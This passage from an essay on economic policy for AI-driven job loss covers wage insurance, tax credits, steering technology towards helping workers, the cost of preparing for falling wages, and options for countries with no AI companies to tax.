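| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments for basic needs, rules to manage the pace of job losses |
| Above historical peaks | Sustained income support, possibly with a basic income, public wealth funds and new taxes |

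Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. A driver whose salary falls from $60,000 to $40,000 might receive half the difference, or $10,000 a year, for two years. Anthropic cites an American study in which the program paid for itself by increasing employment, but reports less encouraging results from Canada and Germany.

Tax credits would reward companies that adopt AI but move their staff into different roles. Similar schemes have saved jobs in recessions, but they have also kept unproductive companies alive and attracted fraud. Existing tax rules may favour spending on AI over training staff. In an earlier collection of policy ideas from Anthropic, Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center argues that US companies can deduct the cost of AI systems immediately but face many restrictions when they deduct the cost of training staff.

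Anthropic would support regulating the pace of job losses only at the second level, and only if the rules applied to every company. It isn't yet ready to recommend specific policies for the third level. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* that the company committed an initial $200 million to research on AI's economic effects. Anthropic sells the technology that might replace workers, so it benefits if taxpayers fund the adjustment, although it says it is willing to pay its fair share.

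These measures slow the loss of jobs but not AI research. A company could keep all its staff, collect the tax credit and buy the most advanced AI available, while its supplier raced to build the next model. Delaying job losses helps people negotiate a better arrangement, but offers little protection from a misaligned system.

### Steering technology towards workers

Governments could also try to influence what inventors build. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, find that this is worth more when the safety net works badly. An example with invented numbers shows why. An AI system that replaces workers raises output by $100 per worker, but wages fall by $40 and owners gain $140. Another system that helps workers do their jobs raises output by only $80, of which workers get $50 and owners $30.

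If the government could transfer money with little waste, the first system would be better for everyone. To leave workers $50 better off, the government has to give each of them $90. If 10% of the tax is wasted, it has to take $100 from the owners, who still keep $40 of their gain. But if half is wasted, it has to take $180, which is more than the $140 the owners gained, and the second system is the better choice. A promise with a 50% chance of failing causes much the same problem as a 50% loss, so steering also insures against broken promises.

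Korinek contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of jobs, with headsets that guide less skilled workers through complicated tasks. He suggests lowering taxes on work, taking jobs into account in public research funding, and giving workers more influence over the technology their employers buy. But the two kinds of technology may be hard to tell apart. A headset that guides a mechanic also records how mechanics work, and its maker could use those recordings to train a robot.

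Korinek and Stiglitz find that the benefits of steering technology rise up to a point as technology devalues work, then decline. Past that point, redistribution should take over, and they would steer technology towards human wellbeing instead of productivity at work.

### Preparing for a future that may not come

Nobody knows whether work will lose its value, and even Amodei's emphasis has shifted. According to Fortune (2026), he warned in January that AI could create a lasting underclass. In May he stressed that people whose jobs were 90% automated could become ten times as productive at the remaining 10%, and in June he returned to the possibility of lasting job losses.

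The cost of preparing unnecessarily is fairly small. A country that produces $90,000 per person could spend 0.5% of output on preparation for ten years, or $4,500 per person in total. If wages collapsed and the country wasn't ready, people might go without a $24,000 income for five years, a loss of $120,000 each. If preparation had a 50% chance of preventing that loss, it would be worth the money as long as the chance of a collapse was above 7.5%.

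Much of the spending would also be useful in an ordinary economy. Families would still own their capital accounts, and a modern benefits system would help in any recession. The greater danger is that a generous promise would discourage people from learning skills they turn out to need. Payments that grow with the share of income going to capital would reduce this danger, because they would stay small while most people could earn a living.

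Delaying unnecessarily has drawbacks too. Job subsidies that help in a temporary slump could do harm if the change is lasting, because they tie income more closely to employment. Anthropic expects to phase out some of its own measures in that case, but the companies and workers who receive a subsidy will want to keep it. A law could give job subsidies an end date that only a new vote could extend, while leaving capital accounts permanent.

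Brookings sorts proposals into brakes, which slow automation; steers, which influence employers and workers; buffers, which protect incomes; and shifts, which change the role of work or the ownership of wealth. It recommends using all four and favours political bargains that survive changes of government, as Social Security has. Korinek also wants to steer technology now while building new institutions. Doing both seems right, because institutions take years to build and delay is of little value if nobody uses the time. The risk is that brakes and buffers will satisfy voters, and governments will put off the shifts until workers have lost the power to demand them.

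### Countries with no AI companies to tax

Most countries face a harder version of the problem. AI could reduce the value of the low-paid work that many of them sell abroad, and they have no large AI companies of their own. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that, for the people of such a country, it makes no difference whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems keep the profits.

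If AI earns $10 billion in a country and foreigners own 90% of it, a 30% tax on local owners raises only $0.3 billion. Taxing everything the AI earns there at the same rate would raise $3 billion, but only if the foreign companies reported their profits in that country. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would avoid this problem, because the customer's country would collect it. They want it passed early, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax could raise little, however. If people spent an average of $200 a year on AI, a 10% tax would raise $20 per person annually.

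Rich countries could share their gains with people abroad. Paying $24,000 to each of the world's eight billion people would cost $192 trillion a year, more than the world now produces. Paying each person $1,000 would cost $8 trillion a year, or about 7% of world output. In 1970, the United Nations set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, and in 2024 only four of the main donor countries met it. People abroad can't vote out a government that breaks a promise to pay them.

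Amodei proposes a coalition whose membership would initially favour democracies. It would share AI's benefits, deny advanced chips to adversaries, and coordinate economic support, since a jobs crisis in one country can spread to others. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so a rich member could leave once it no longer needed the others. The Windfall Clause could send company profits abroad without relying on governments, but companies would have to sign it first.

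A country without AI companies could also buy shares in foreign ones, as Norway's oil fund does. The companies' home governments could freeze those shares, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, though a peaceful investor would have less to fear. But poor countries have little money to invest, and many would struggle to distribute the returns, since only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, according to Anthropic.
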